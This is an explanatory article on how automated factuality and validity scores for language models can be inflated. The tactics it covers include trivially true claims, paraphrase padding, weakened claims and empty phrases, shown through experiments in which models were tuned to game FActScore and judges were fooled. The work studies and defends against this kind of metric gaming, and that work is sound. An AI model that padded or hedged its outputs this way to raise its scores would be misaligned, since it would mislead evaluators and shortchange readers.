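# How factuality and validity scores can reward trivially true outputs, and how informativeness can be measured alongside accuracy

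## How automated checks score correctness, and what they leave out

Automated factuality evaluation uses software, usually a language model, to check whether the statements in a machine-written text are correct. Most current methods split the text into short claims, check each one against evidence such as Wikipedia or web search results, and report the share that pass. Researchers use these scores to compare models and as a reward when training new ones. Similar methods exist for knowledge graphs, which store facts as a network of labelled links.

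*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes two texts about the footballer Adil Rami, both generated with a language model, that illustrate how such a score can mislead. The first is an ordinary biography covering his position as a central defender, his physical style of play, his time at AC Milan and his charity work, and 81.5% of its claims passed the check. For the second, the prompt asked for something tautological and easily verifiable about Rami, repeated several times in different words. The model replied that he is a professional football player, that he is part of a football squad, and that he plays in a football league. A checker that accepts all of these sentences gives the second text 100%, even though the biography, despite its errors, would be more useful to someone who wanted to know about Rami.

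### Splitting a text and checking the pieces

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that most later methods follow. Its unit is the "atomic fact", a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. It uses atomic facts instead of whole sentences because a sentence often mixes true and false information, and a yes-or-no verdict on the mixture is either too harsh or too lenient.

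Lage and Ostermann (2025) describe the automated version in *OpenFActScore*. A program splits the text into sentences, and a language model with a few worked examples in its prompt breaks each sentence into atomic facts. For each fact, a search program retrieves the five most relevant passages from a stored copy of Wikipedia. A second model receives the passages, the fact and the question "True or False?", and the score is the proportion of facts it labels true.

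The procedure rests on three assumptions, which Min and colleagues state: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, the source does not contradict itself, and every fact is equally important. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the first two assumptions hold fairly well there. Equal importance is a much stronger assumption. Under it, the fact that a queen was a person counts as much as the fact that she was cut out of the succession.

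SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, extends the approach beyond biographies. It reuses FActScore's splitting prompt almost unchanged and adds two steps before checking. A language model rewrites each claim to make sense alone, for instance by replacing "he" with a name, and then filters out claims that are irrelevant to the prompt. For each remaining claim, the model writes search queries, runs them on Google and gives a final verdict, as *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes.

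Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected that FActScore and SAFE extract every claim, including opinions and personal anecdotes that no search could confirm. Their metric, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details of time and place that identify it. The extracting model works sentence by sentence, with up to three earlier sentences and one later sentence as context, so the claims need no rewriting afterwards. Each claim then becomes a Google query, and a model compares the claim with up to ten results. The model can judge a claim supported, contradicted or inconclusive, but Song and colleagues merge the last two verdicts into a single unsupported class. A true claim that the search results don't support is therefore scored the same as a false one.

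How a method splits a text into claims affects the score. VeriScore keeps "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" as one claim, so a wrong date makes the whole claim fail. A method that splits more finely would extract three claims, and two would still pass. Fine splitting also produces obvious claims that the text never made separately. In Song and colleagues' comparison, SAFE split a remark that Longwood House is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world into four claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place". Elsewhere it extracted "3.2 is a number". Such claims are almost certain to pass, and they are counted even when nobody is trying to pad the text.

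### Precision, recall and F1@K

Let T be the number of claims in a text and S the number the checker finds supported. Factual precision is P = S/T. FActScore averages P over the prompts the model answered, so it excludes refusals. Min and colleagues note that the score measures precision, not recall, and that a model may score higher if it refuses often or states fewer facts.

Recall normally means the share of the facts an answer should contain that it does contain. For an open question nobody has the complete list. SAFE and VeriScore put a fixed budget of K supported claims in its place:

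R = min(1, S/K)

Recall rises with each supported claim until there are K, then stays at 1. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), and equals zero when S, the number of supported claims, is zero. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual*, use the same formulas and, following earlier work, call S the detail level.

Suppose a biography contains 40 claims, 32 of them supported, and another text contains five obvious claims, all supported. The obvious text has the higher precision, 1.0 to 0.8. With K set to 20, the biography has full recall and an F1@20 of 0.89, while the obvious text has a recall of 0.25 and an F1@20 of 0.40. This ranking is more sensible, but recall depends only on the number of supported claims, so a text of 20 obvious, supported claims would get a perfect score.

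Papers choose K differently. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims extracted from all the models' responses for each type of task. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which also uses VeriScore, describes K as the median number of supported claims, which cannot exceed the median number extracted from the same responses. For LongFact, the set of prompts that accompanies SAFE, *HalluLens* (2025) describes recall as relative to the length people prefer and gives scores at K = 64 and K = 178. *FactAlign* (2024) reports F1@100. Amatya and colleagues use 20 for biographies and 19 for general fact-seeking instructions, both medians from an earlier pool of responses.

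F1@K depends heavily on the choice of K. A response with 15 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.75 whatever K is, but its F1@K is 0.75 at K = 20, 0.36 at K = 64 and 0.25 at K = 100. Scores with different values of K are therefore not comparable. If K is the median over a pool of models, it reflects how much those models wrote, which may have little to do with how much a good answer needs.

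FActScore's software has a simpler guard against very short answers, a length penalty. In the code that Min (2023) released, a response with n claims has its precision multiplied by exp(1 − γ/n) if n is at most γ, and keeps its full precision if n is larger. The default γ is 10. Five claims keep 37% of their score, three keep about 10%, and a single claim keeps almost nothing. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, explain the purpose: without a penalty, a response with one correct fact would score 100% and beat a response with a hundred facts and one mistake. (They print the formula as exp((1 − γ)/n), which would give 0.41 at ten claims and then jump to 1 at eleven. The released code has no such jump.)

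Ten claims is a low threshold. The package's documentation, PyPI's *FActScore*, equates this to roughly two sentences, and users can turn the penalty off by setting γ to zero. The penalty depends only on the number of claims, so a short paragraph of obvious statements can avoid it completely. The same documentation treats the number of facts per response and the share of prompts answered as indications of recall, to be read alongside the score.

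### Triples and the models that judge them

In a knowledge graph, each fact is a triple of head, relation and tail, such as (diabetes, is_a, disease). Language models now extract many triples directly from text, and somebody has to decide which ones to keep. *TRIAGE* (2026) separates this task, validation, from the older task of completion, which ranks candidates for a missing entry in the graph. Validation takes one finished triple and returns a yes or a no. The share of triples that pass is an item-level score because it averages separate judgments. A graph-level score would measure a property of the whole graph, such as how much of a source document it captures or how well it helps a system answer questions.

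The validator is often an LLM judge, a language model that assigns labels in place of a human rater. It receives the triple, instructions and sometimes a source text, and returns a label from a fixed list. The instructions determine what counts as a pass, and they can differ considerably even between checks that use the same terms.

Some judges check whether a text supports a claim. In the prompt from *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), a triple is faithful only if the source document states or directly implies it, so a true triple that is absent from the document counts as a hallucination. The same prompt treats soundness as a separate dimension. *Beyond Questions* (2026) uses entailment to measure both precision and recall. For precision, the judge decides whether retrieved passages entail the model's triple, contradict it or do neither. For recall,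 it decides whether the model's triples entail a triple from a reference list.

Other judges rely on general knowledge. Using the medical prompt in *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026), a judge passes a triple if it makes a defensible medical claim, is precise, and has a head and tail that form a clear pair under the relation. The judge may not reject a triple just because it is obscure, but the prompt has no rule about triples that are too obvious. The triple (diabetes, is_a, disease) easily meets all three conditions.

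In this kind of evaluation, a validity score is the share of a graph's triples that a judge accepts as well formed and consistent with the graph's relations and categories. *GraphMERT* (2025), which describes a system that extracts a diabetes graph from medical abstracts, uses one alongside a factuality score. Validity does not measure how important a triple is, so a triple with a broad category as its tail is likely to pass.

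### Truth, relevance, informativeness and coverage

A single claim can easily be true, relevant or informative without being all three. The table lists four claims that might appear in a reply to the prompt "Tell me a bio of Mary I of England".

| Claim | True | Relevant | Informative | Would a web search support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary I was a person. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The Thames flows through London. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
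| Mary I died in 1603. | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mary I's mother was Catherine of Aragon. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Precision follows the last column, and three of these four claims pass. Only one of the three belongs in a useful biography.

A generated text can be false even when a source supports each of its claims. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, describe a generated biography that says Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but the birth year is a swimmer's and the death year is that of an American football figure with the same name. Because each claim is supported, the biography's FActScore is 100% by definition, even though it describes a man who never existed.

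As the checks became automatic, they partly stopped accounting for relevance. Min and colleagues' human annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant to the prompt, whereas the automated FActScore labels facts only as supported or not supported. SAFE does filter for relevance, but Song and colleagues complain that it also removes verifiable claims. VeriScore removes unverifiable claims rather than irrelevant ones, so it would keep the sentence about the Thames. Amatya and colleagues criticize these metrics in general for crediting supported claims whether or not they answer the prompt.

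Informativeness is how much a claim tells a reader beyond what the topic or question already implies. Jiang and colleagues weight each claim by its surprisal, −log P(claim | bleached claims). "Bleached" claims are statements that hold for nearly any subject of the same type, such as that a person exists or breathes. A claim with a probability of 0.99 given that its subject is a person has a weight of about 0.01 in natural logarithms, while one with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of about 3. False claims can also have high surprisal, so the measure makes sense only together with a check for truth. Informativeness also depends on what the reader already knows. The claim that Rami is a footballer is informative the first time, because his name alone does not imply it, but later paraphrases add nothing.

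Checking claims one at a time does not measure coverage, which is a property of the whole output. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I that is accurate about her parents, her father's annulled marriage and her exclusion from the succession, but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A claim-by-claim check finds nothing to mark down. A larger S would not necessarily help, since ten more facts about her childhood would raise the detail level and still leave out how she became queen. To detect the omission, an evaluator needs a list of what the answer should contain, such as the required points against which *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) scores each response. FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore do not use such a list, which is a large part of why they are easy to run on a new prompt.

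## Why a score that counts only correctness favours obvious claims

FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore check only the claims a text makes, so the model writing the text determines which claims are averaged. Adding a claim raises the expected average if the claim's chance of being correct is higher than the current average.

### The effect of one more claim

Take a text with T claims, S of them supported, and a factual precision of P = S/T. The model adds a claim that has probability p of passing the check. The expected number of supported claims becomes S + p and the total becomes T + 1, so the expected change in precision is

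(S + p)/(T + 1) − S/T = (p − P)/(T + 1)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than P. A new claim affects the expected score only through its probability of passing, raising the score if it is more likely to pass than the average claim already in the text and lowering it if it is less likely.

Suppose 7 of a biography's 10 claims are supported, for a precision of 70%. Adding ten obvious truths raises precision to 85% (17 out of 20), and adding fifty instead raises it to 95% (57 out of 60), though the three errors remain. If the model adds ten substantial claims, each with a 65% chance of being right, the expected precision falls to 67.5%, even though the reader would probably learn six or seven new facts.

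Deleting a claim raises a text's expected precision whenever that claim is less likely to pass than the text's average claim. A model that keeps deleting such claims ends up with only its safest ones, perhaps a single sentence. Replacing a claim that has probability p of passing with one that has a higher probability p′ also raises expected precision, by (p′ − p)/T for a text of T claims, whatever the current score.

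Padding can raise the score because the score is an average over the text's claims. The chance that a text contains no errors, by contrast, cannot rise as the text gets longer, since the longer version is fully correct only if the shorter one was. An average also doesn't require the claims to be consistent. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a text that claims a coin landed heads and also claims it landed tails can score 50%, because one of the two claims must be right.

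### Weaker claims are at least as safe

A model doesn't have to change the subject to find safer claims, because it can weaken the ones it already has. Claim A entails claim B if B is true in every situation in which A is true. It follows that

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) ≥ P(A)

A claim is never more probable than a weaker claim it entails. "Mary I died on 17 November 1558" entails "Mary I died in 1558", which entails "Mary I died in the sixteenth century". A model that is unsure of the date might assign these claims probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.99. In a ten-claim text, replacing the exact date with the century would raise expected precision by 3.9 percentage points.

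In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) distinguishes two ways of weakening a general statement. Starting from "all orbits of heavenly bodies are circles", one can narrow the subject to get "all orbits of planets are circles", or broaden the predicate to get "all orbits of heavenly bodies are ellipses", since a circle is a kind of ellipse. Doing both gives "all orbits of planets are ellipses", which follows from each of the other three statements and is the hardest of the four to refute.

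Claims in a knowledge graph can be weakened in the same ways. The triple (type 2 diabetes, is_a, metabolic disease) entails (type 2 diabetes, is_a, disease), so replacing the tail with a broader category cannot make the triple less likely to be true.

A model that can reliably give the year of Mary's death but not the day should give only the year. But a model that could also give the exact day and leaves it out gets the same factual precision score.

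### Information content

The usual measure of how much a claim tells someone is its information content, in bits:

I(A) = −log₂ P(A)

A claim with a probability of 1/2 has one bit of information, a claim with a probability of 1/1024 has ten, and a certainty has none. Under the same probabilities, the more likely of two claims always has less information. Weakening a claim can therefore make it safer, but never riskier or more informative.

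Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) developed this measure for sentences in a simple formal language in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*. Their running example is a census of three people, a, b and c, that records only whether each person is male or female and young or old. There are 64 possible results. If all are equally likely, "a is female" is true in 32 of them and has one bit of information. "a is a young male and b is a young female" is true in four and has four bits. The sentence "a is male or young, or b is female or young, or c is female or old" is true in 63, so it has a 98.4% chance of being right but only about 0.02 bits of information.

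The contrast becomes more extreme as more statements are combined. If ten independent statements each have an even chance of being true, joining them with "or" gives a sentence that is 99.9% likely to be true but has only 0.0014 bits of information, while joining them with "and" gives one that has ten bits but is less than 0.1% likely to be true.

Like surprisal, information content does not depend on truth. A contradiction has infinite information content, and Carnap and Bar-Hillel describe it as "too informative to be true".

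They also define the information that a sentence A adds to existing knowledge K as −log₂ P(A | K), which is zero whenever K entails A. Jiang and colleagues' surprisal weight has this form, with the bleached claims as K. By this measure, a text that gives the exact date of Mary's death and then four vaguer versions of it has five supported claims, but no more information than its first sentence.

The amount of information in a claim depends on whose knowledge K represents. Carnap and Bar-Hillel assume an ideal receiver who knows all of logic and mathematics, so "17 × 19 = 323" carries no information, although they acknowledge that it might inform an actual person. Popper argues that logic alone cannot supply the probabilities for measurable properties such as length, because the choice of scale depends on empirical knowledge. Any particular number of bits is therefore open to dispute, but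 the ordering of claims by entailment holds under every assignment of probabilities.

### Popper and Levi on truth and content

Popper had already connected content with improbability in 1934, in the German original of his book. He argued that the more possible observations a statement rules out, the more empirical content it has and the lower its logical probability. He concluded that scientists should prefer the theories they can test most severely, which are the improbable ones.

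In a later appendix, Popper criticizes using a hypothesis's probability, given the evidence, to measure how well the evidence confirms it. Suppose an object has one of four equally likely colours, including blue, red and yellow, and someone learns that it is not yellow. The probability that it is blue rises from 1/4 to 1/3, while the probability that it is not red falls from 3/4 to 2/3. The evidence supports "blue" and counts against "not red", yet "not red" is still twice as probable because it rules out only one colour. Popper writes that a hypothesis may be very probable "simply because it tells us nothing, or very little".

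Karl Popper wanted a measure of confirmation whose highest possible value rises with a statement's content, so that a tautology would score zero. Under factual precision, by contrast, a tautology is the safest claim a model can make, because it is always true.

Isaac Levi, another philosopher, treated choosing what to believe as a decision with two goals. William James had urged people to seek truth and avoid error. Levi (2016), in *How infallible but corrigible full belief is possible*, replies that James should have said "Seek Information and avoid Error". Someone who collects trivial truths follows both of James's instructions but gains little information.

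Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, sets out Levi's method, which dates back to a book of 1967. A person should accept the conclusion A that has the highest value of

Q(A) − q·M(A)

Q(A) is the person's probability that A is true. M(A) is a second probability, used only to measure information, so an informative conclusion has a low M. q represents boldness, or how much risk of error the person will accept to gain information. Levi requires q to be no greater than 1, because a person with a higher q could prefer a contradiction to suspending judgment.

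In Olsson's example, a liquid will turn red, white or blue after a chemical reaction. A person gives red a probability of 0.9, white 0.09 and blue 0.01, and M is 1/3 for each colour. The table gives the value of three possible conclusions at different levels of boldness.

| Conclusion | q = 0 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.90 | 0.83 | **0.80** |
| Red or white | 0.99 | **0.86** | 0.79 |
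| Red, white or blue | **1.00** | 0.80 | 0.70 |

With q at 0.3, the best choice is to predict red. With q at 0.2, it is to say only "red or white". With q at 0, it is to say only that the liquid will be one of the three colours, which the person already knew. Olsson describes someone with q = 0 as an inductive sceptic, who never goes beyond current beliefs. For a single-claim answer, expected factual precision is just Q, so a model that maximizes expected precision behaves like this sceptic.

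Levi's use of two probabilities allows a claim to be nearly certain for the writer and still surprising to the reader. A model may assign a probability of 99.9% to the claim that Mary's mother was Catherine of Aragon, while a reader who knows nothing about the Tudors could not have guessed the name. A text can therefore be both precise and informative, as good reference books are. Precision and informativeness conflict when a model has used up the informative facts it can state reliably and must choose between a risky fact and an obvious one.

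Olsson argues, against Levi, that "red or white" does not answer the question, because an answer should end the inquiry and somebody who wants to know the colour would keep looking. Levi replies that partial suspension of judgment is a legitimate position, and nobody should rule it out by stipulation. Both points matter for evaluation, where a score should not force a model to guess but should reflect that a hedged claim leaves part of the question open.

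### Why counting claims does not repair the score

The length penalty, the detail level and F1@K all address very short answers by taking the number of claims into account. None of them can distinguish a substantial text from a long enough list of trivial truths.

If a score depends only on the number of claims in a text (T) and the number that are supported (S), and never falls when S rises while T stays fixed, then trivially true claims do at least as well as any others. A text with T trivial claims, all accepted by the checker, has the highest possible S for that T, so it scores at least as high as any other text with T claims. This applies to precision with or without a length penalty, the detail level, F1@K, and any sum of these with positive weights.

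The proof requires enough trivial truths, and these are plentiful. For example, Mary I was not born in 1901, nor in 1902, nor in 1903. None of these claims paraphrases another, so a filter that removes only repetition would keep them all.

A length penalty can increase the reward for padding. Under FActScore's default setting, a text with four supported claims out of five has a precision of 0.80, but the penalty lowers its score to 0.29. If the model adds five obviously true claims, nine out of ten are supported, the penalty no longer applies, and the score rises to 0.90. Without the penalty, the same padding would raise the score only from 0.80 to 0.90.

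F1@K is a better repair. When S is no greater than K, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S/(T + K)

As long as the number of supported claims, S, stays within K, adding a claim to a text of T claims raises the expected F1@K if the new claim's chance of being supported is above S/(T + K), which is half the current score. For example, a text with 7 supported claims out of 10 has an F1@20 of 0.47, so any new claim with more than a 23% chance of being supported raises the expected score. Under plain precision, the threshold would be 70%. F1@K therefore encourages a model to include facts it is moderately sure of.

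But the gain from adding a claim still increases with p and with nothing else about the claim. Adding ten facts that each have a 70% chance of passing raises the expected F1@20 to 0.70, while adding ten obvious truths raises it to 0.85. Once the text has K supported claims, recall stays at 1 and the threshold for p is again the current precision, so the original incentive fully returns.

A simple count of supported claims also fails to penalise false ones. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out that even combining the count with precision is not enough. They imagine a model that recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question, so that its responses are accurate and detailed but useless.

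Chen and colleagues' training reward has three parts. In the notation used here, the first two are S/(T + 1) and λ·log(1 + S), where λ sets the weight of detail. Both depend only on the counts, so the proof covers them. For a list of n trivial truths, they add up to n/(n + 1) + λ·log(1 + n), which keeps growing as the list gets longer. The third part is a bonus if a language model judges the response better than one from a reference model. The bonus depends on the text's content, so the proof does not cover it, and how well it protects against trivial truths depends on how well the language model judges.

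### When the incentive applies

The argument assumes that something selects which claims appear in the output. This selection need not be deliberate. A developer might train a model on the score, keep the highest-scoring of several drafts, or delete doubtful claims before publication. If the evaluator instead asks what year Mary died and accepts only a year, a vague reply fails and the model gains nothing by adding obvious facts. If nobody has tuned a group of models towards the score, differences in their precision on the same prompts may mostly reflect real differences in how often they make mistakes.

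The entailment result is about truth, but p is the probability that a checker accepts the claim. A checker that looks for a matching passage might accept "Mary I died in 1558" and reject a vaguer version that no source states directly. VeriScore also discards some vague claims before checking them. With these checkers, the claims most likely to be accepted are obvious facts that many sources state outright, not necessarily the vaguest claims.

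The algebra gives the direction of the incentive, but experiments are needed to measure its effect on a real model. To follow the incentive, the model has to be able to tell which of its claims are safe, and a prompt that asks for detail, or earlier training to be helpful, may counteract it. Chen and colleagues did find that optimizing for factuality alone made responses much shorter and less detailed.

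## Tests that raise scores by adding obvious or empty text

If obvious claims are more likely to pass than the claims a model normally makes, a model that writes only obvious claims should get higher factual precision. Jiang and colleagues tested this by training models to write obvious claims and by padding faulty biographies with them.

### Models tuned to write obvious or repetitive biographies

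Jiang and colleagues took five people from the FActScore data and wrote two bad biographies of each by hand. One contained only facts that are true of almost anybody, such as that Emmett Skilton has a life, Toyoko Tokiwa has weight, and Song Kang won't live forever. The other rephrased a single easy fact about twenty times, saying that Kalki Koechlin holds Indian nationality, is an Indian citizen, comes from India, and so on. The researchers gave these examples to Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model, and had it write similar texts about people from a new set of 1,024. They then fine-tuned Mistral and the much smaller GPT-2, from 2019, on the results. The tuned models answered ordinary requests for a biography in the uninformative or repetitive style.

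Mistral's ordinary biographies had an average FActScore of 54.0%, compared with 83.0% for its uninformative ones and 78.0% for its repetitive ones. GPT-2, a far less capable model, scored 82.2% with uninformative text, 28 points above Mistral's ordinary biographies, but only 35.4% with repetitive text. Jiang and colleagues suggest that repetition requires some knowledge of the person, since a model that repeats one fact twenty times has to get that fact right to score well.

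The gain was much smaller where normal answers already scored well. With uninformative text, Mistral's FActScore rose from 81.5% to 88.7% on cultural topics and from 79.9% to 86.7% on geographic ones. On medical questions scored with SAFE, the score barely moved, from 83.4% to 83.6%. This fits the rule that a new claim helps only if it is more likely to pass than the average existing claim. It also shows that truisms can fail. A checker that requires a supporting passage can reject the claim that Rami breathes, because encyclopedias rarely mention such facts.

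VeriScore was less easily inflated than FActScore. On geographic topics, normal answers scored 78.7%, repetitive ones 78.9% and uninformative ones only 67.4%, probably because VeriScore skips vague claims and counts a claim as unsupported when the search results are inconclusive. Jiang and colleagues say the VeriScore results follow a similar trend to the FActScore results. That is true of the scores after their repair, but not of the raw score for uninformative text. They ran this test with only one model in one domain, so it is weak evidence that VeriScore is robust to truisms in general.

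### Padding a text that contains errors

In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues made ordinary Mistral biographies less accurate and then tried to raise their scores again with padding. They extracted each biography's supported claims, had a language model falsify each claim with a probability of one half, and had another model merge the results into a readable text. The average FActScore fell from 54.0% to 47.7%. The drop is probably this small because rebuilding the text from supported claims also removed the original errors. They then appended sentences from the tuned models to the altered biographies.

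Padding raised the damaged biographies' score without correcting any errors. Adding six uninformative sentences raised it to 54.2%, just above the originals' score, and adding ten raised it to 57.0%. Adding ten repetitive sentences raised it to 56.2%.

On cultural topics, it took about fifty sentences of padding to restore the score. Damaging the texts lowered it from 81.5% to 72.4%, and padding raised it to 81.3% after forty sentences and 82.2% after fifty. A rough calculation explains why biographies needed less. If padding passes at the same rate as the uninformative texts did, it has to make up about 18% of the claims to restore a biography's score, but about 56% for a text on a cultural topic. A reader would notice that a text was more than half filler, but might think a biography with about one filler claim in five was just badly written.

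### How CORE filters claims

Jiang and colleagues propose a fix called CORE, which runs between splitting and checking. It selects an informative, duplicate-free subset of the claims from any splitter and passes only that subset to the checker.

It starts from H, the list of bleached claims. For biographies there are nine, including "X is a person", "X is famous" and "somebody knows X". A user can write the list or have a language model generate it. The weight of a claim c is its surprisal given this list. Because estimating that for the whole list at once proved less stable, CORE uses a model trained to estimate how probable one sentence is given another, applies it to each bleached claim h separately, and keeps the smallest result:

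w(c) = min over h in H of −log P(c | h)

A claim therefore gets a low weight if any item on the list makes it likely. As a safeguard, a second model tests whether any bleached claim entails c, and if one does, the weight is set to zero. CORE then subtracts a small constant from every weight, so an entailed claim ends up with a negative weight and the selection step leaves it out. (The formula in the paper's appendix reverses this test, which would set the weights of informative claims to zero, but the text makes the intention clear.) CORE can also set a claim's weight to zero if the claim comes from a sentence that is irrelevant to the prompt.

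Next, CORE tests every pair of claims for entailment. If one claim entails the other, at most one of them can stay. Let xᵢ be 1 if CORE keeps claim i and 0 if it drops it. The selection is then an integer programming problem, meaning an optimization in which the variables can take only whole values:

maximize Σ wᵢxᵢ

subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or claim j entails claim i

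CORE also limits claims invented by the splitter by requiring that a chosen minimum share of the selected claims follow from the sentences they came from. If that minimum is 80%, CORE can keep one unfaithful claim for every four faithful ones.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the method with a two-sentence biography. The first sentence describes Adil Rami as a professional football player, and the second describes him as a centre-forward and a member of a squad. The splitter turns the biography into nine claims, several of them identical.

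| Claim | Times extracted | Informativeness | Supported? | Kept by CORE? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rami is a professional football player. | 1 | Medium | Yes | No |
| Rami is a football player. | 3 | Low | Yes | Once |
| Rami plays football. | 2 | Low | Yes | No |
| Rami is a professional. | 1 | Low | Yes | Yes |
| Rami is a centre-forward. | 1 | High | No | Yes |
| Rami is a member of a football squad. | 1 | Low | Yes | Yes |

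Without CORE, eight of the nine claims pass, for a score of 89%. CORE keeps four, of which three pass, so the score falls to 75%. The text's one substantial claim, which is wrong, now counts for a quarter of the score instead of a ninth.

"Professional football player" entails both "professional" and "football player", so CORE must choose between the combined claim and its two parts. It prefers the combined claim when

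P(combined) < P(part 1) × P(part 2)

and otherwise the parts. This rule also handles the coin that supposedly landed both heads and tails. If "heads and tails" has a probability of 0.01, its weight is 4.6, while the two separate claims have a total weight of only 1.4. CORE keeps the contradiction, which fails, and the text scores 0 instead of 50%. The defence works only if the splitter has produced the combined claim as well as its parts.

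The example also shows how much the score depends on the entailment model. The published solution keeps both "centre-forward" and "football player". If a stricter model classified every centre-forward as a football player, the best selection would be "professional football player", "centre-forward" and "member of a football squad", and the score would be 67%.

### Scores with CORE, and its costs

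The table gives average scores in percent, before and after adding CORE.

| Test | Mistral, normal | Mistral, uninformative | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 | 82.2 → 0.68 |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7 → 61.3 | 84.8 → 29.6 | 80.6 → 14.5 | 70.3 → 0.35 |
| Culture, FActScore | 81.5 → 79.7 | 88.7 → 40.4 | 87.9 → 26.4 | 87.1 → 3.41 |
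| Geography, FActScore | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 | 75.8 → 1.68 |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.23 | 87.3 → 1.76 | 49.5 → 0.0 |

In every row, normal answers now score well above the uninformative and repetitive ones. Padding also helps little. With CORE, the undamaged biographies score 49.6% and the damaged ones 41.0%. None of the amounts of padding that Jiang and colleagues tried raises the damaged ones above 43.1%.

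The adjusted score is harder to interpret than plain precision. GPT-2's uninformative biographies score close to zero even though most of their claims are true, because those claims are too obvious to pass the filter. Averages this low suggest that a text with no remaining claims counts as zero. The repetitive biographies' scores are more puzzling, because a correct fact repeated twenty times should leave one supported claim and a score of 100%. One possible reason is that the examples for this style also led the models to list alternatives for uncertain facts. The weighting may also contribute, because CORE tends to keep the least probable of several overlapping claims, which is also the one most likely to be wrong.

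CORE lowers the score of normal text most in medicine, by 12 points. The scores alone don't show whether the filter is removing true background statements that add nothing or facts a patient would want.

CORE also depends on its entailment models, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. They compared three and found that the resulting scores correlated at 0.98 or higher. But they used ordinary Mistral outputs, and the scores might not agree as closely on text written to confuse the filter.

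The CORE paper says that human ground truth for factual precision is hard to obtain, so it instead checked that bad text no longer outscored normal text. It did not compare the adjusted scores with human ratings of the same texts. The results therefore show that CORE penalizes these two styles, but not that 49.6% is a better estimate than 54.0% of how good Mistral's biographies are.

Another weakness of CORE is that its weights only decide which claims enter the average, where every claim counts equally. A model could therefore fill a biography of Mary I with distinct, easy facts that are not on the bleached list, such as that she lived in England and that her father was a king. Jiang and colleagues designed their attacks against metrics without CORE and did not train a model to beat it. They warn that CORE may not stop every attack.

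### Adding empty phrases to summaries

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tried phrases that, unlike truisms, make no factual claim. They tested six metrics that score whether a summary is consistent with its source document. QuestEval generates and answers questions, SummaC-Conv uses a general entailment model, and UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck use models trained for this kind of scoring. ChatGPT-DA asks a language model (here GPT-4o-mini) to rate the summary's consistency.

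To find phrases that might raise scores, Ramprasad and Wallace took the top fifth of summaries according to each metric and looked for word pairs that were unusually common in them. These pairs included "the document" and "document discusses", so they tested the phrase "the document discusses". For each metric, they also wrote a slightly different sentence asserting that the summary is accurate, such as "The summary entails the information the document discusses". They scored both phrases alone, in place of a summary, and then appended them to real summaries.

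The phrases alone scored over 0.2 higher than the real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Appending the phrases to summaries raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15. This was about as large as the increase when people corrected a summary's factual errors, and often larger than the difference in scores between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and those by much smaller ones.

Ramprasad and Wallace give some individual cases, which they chose for their size:

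| Metric | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Summary with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

For UniEval and MiniCheck, the combined score is almost exactly the mean of the other two. In these examples, the phrase raises the score by adding a high value to an average, as an obvious claim does in FActScore. The increases for SummaC-Conv and AlignScore are larger than averaging would produce, so something else must contribute.

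Ramprasad and Wallace ran a related test that is closer to padding a summary with true statements. They took summaries with known errors and had a language model add the source sentence least relevant to each summary. The added sentence is consistent with the source, but the error remains. Scores on every metric except QuestEval and ChatGPT-DA rose disproportionately, in many cases by as much as after a real correction.

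QuestEval's stability does not count in its favor, because its scores also failed to rise when people corrected the errors. ChatGPT-DA did better, since its scores responded to corrections and hardly moved when the researchers added empty phrases. However, it tended to rely on the language model's prior knowledge. When a source contradicted common knowledge, it scored an unsupported but true summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the equivalent mistake with accurate sources. Language models can also be fooled by empty text in other roles. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that many LLM judges accept nearly empty replies when grading answers against a reference. They first noticed the problem when an ordinary training run collapsed.

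One objection to these tests is that the metrics were never meant for such strange inputs, so the results prove little. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that people present the metrics as suitable for any pair of document and summary. Their reply is fair for a leaderboard or a training reward, because the evaluator doesn't control the inputs. It is weaker for someone scoring normal summaries from a familiar system.

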